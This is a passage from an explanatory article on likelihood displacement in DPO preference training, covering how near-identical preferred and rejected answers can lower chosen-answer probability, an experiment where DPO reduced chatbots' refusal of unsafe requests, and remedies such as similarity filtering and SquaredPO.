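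This happens because of how language models represent words. Each word has a vector, a list of numbers that partly reflects its meaning. DPO pushes the model in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's, and the words that line up best with this difference gain the most. Suppose "No" is (3, 1), "Never" is (3, 0) and "Yes" is (−3, 2), where the first number stands for disagreement and the second for some incidental feature, such as informality. If "No" is preferred to "Never", the difference is (0, 1), because their shared disagreement cancels out and only the incidental feature remains. "Yes" scores 2 on that feature and "No" scores 1, so "Yes" gains more.

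Full answers behave similarly, but the model's internal representation of the whole text also matters. Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from these representations. In their tests, training on the pairs with the highest scores caused the largest falls in the chosen answers' probability. The number of edits needed to turn one text into the other did not predict the falls, so a developer can't find the risky pairs just by looking for similar wording.

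The same thing happened when the researchers tried to make two chatbots refuse unsafe requests more often. Each chatbot wrote two answers to every request, and for over 70% of requests, both were refusals. In those cases, and when neither answer was a refusal, the researchers used a small reward model to choose the better answer. When only one was a refusal, they always labeled it as better than the harmful answer. DPO still lowered the refusal rate on the training requests from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT.

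Razin and colleagues then trained the chatbots only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two answers that complied. Refusals became rarer in both cases, and picking winners at random within these pairs gave similar results, so neither the kind of answers compared nor the choice of winner prevented this. This problem is different from noisy labels. A near-tie has little influence on a reward model, but in DPO it can move probability toward answers that nobody compared.

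For two poor answers, a fall in both probabilities could be welcome if better answers replaced them, but the pairs of two harmful answers show that they don't always. Displacement is often harmless in practice, since DPO has improved many models' general performance. But according to *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), several studies have found that DPO tends to make models worse at math and reasoning, where few answers are correct and lost probability can easily go to a wrong one.

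### Preventing the fall

The simplest remedy is to drop the most similar pairs. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores, DPO made refusals more common instead of rarer. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but keeping more than that made refusals fall again. The filter mostly removed pairs of two refusals or two harmful answers, so it has the same drawback as dropping pairs of two unsafe answers from reward-model data.

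Adding a loss term that rewards the model for imitating the chosen answer also prevented the drop, but it raised refusal rates less than filtering did. When both answers are bad, this term also teaches the model to copy a bad one. DPO on human-labeled answers from a varied set of models, instead of the chatbot's own answers, also caused no displacement.

Later methods change the training procedure. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that a DPO update can move probability to answers that were already likely but that nobody preferred, and proposes extra constraints to prevent this. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) introduces SquaredPO, which pulls a chosen answer's probability back toward its original value more strongly the further it falls. With ordinary DPO, 99.63% of the chosen answers that became less likely in the first pass through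 the data kept becoming less likely in all three later passes, compared with 4.21% with SquaredPO. But keeping a chosen answer's probability steady doesn't make the model's answers good if the chosen answer was poor.
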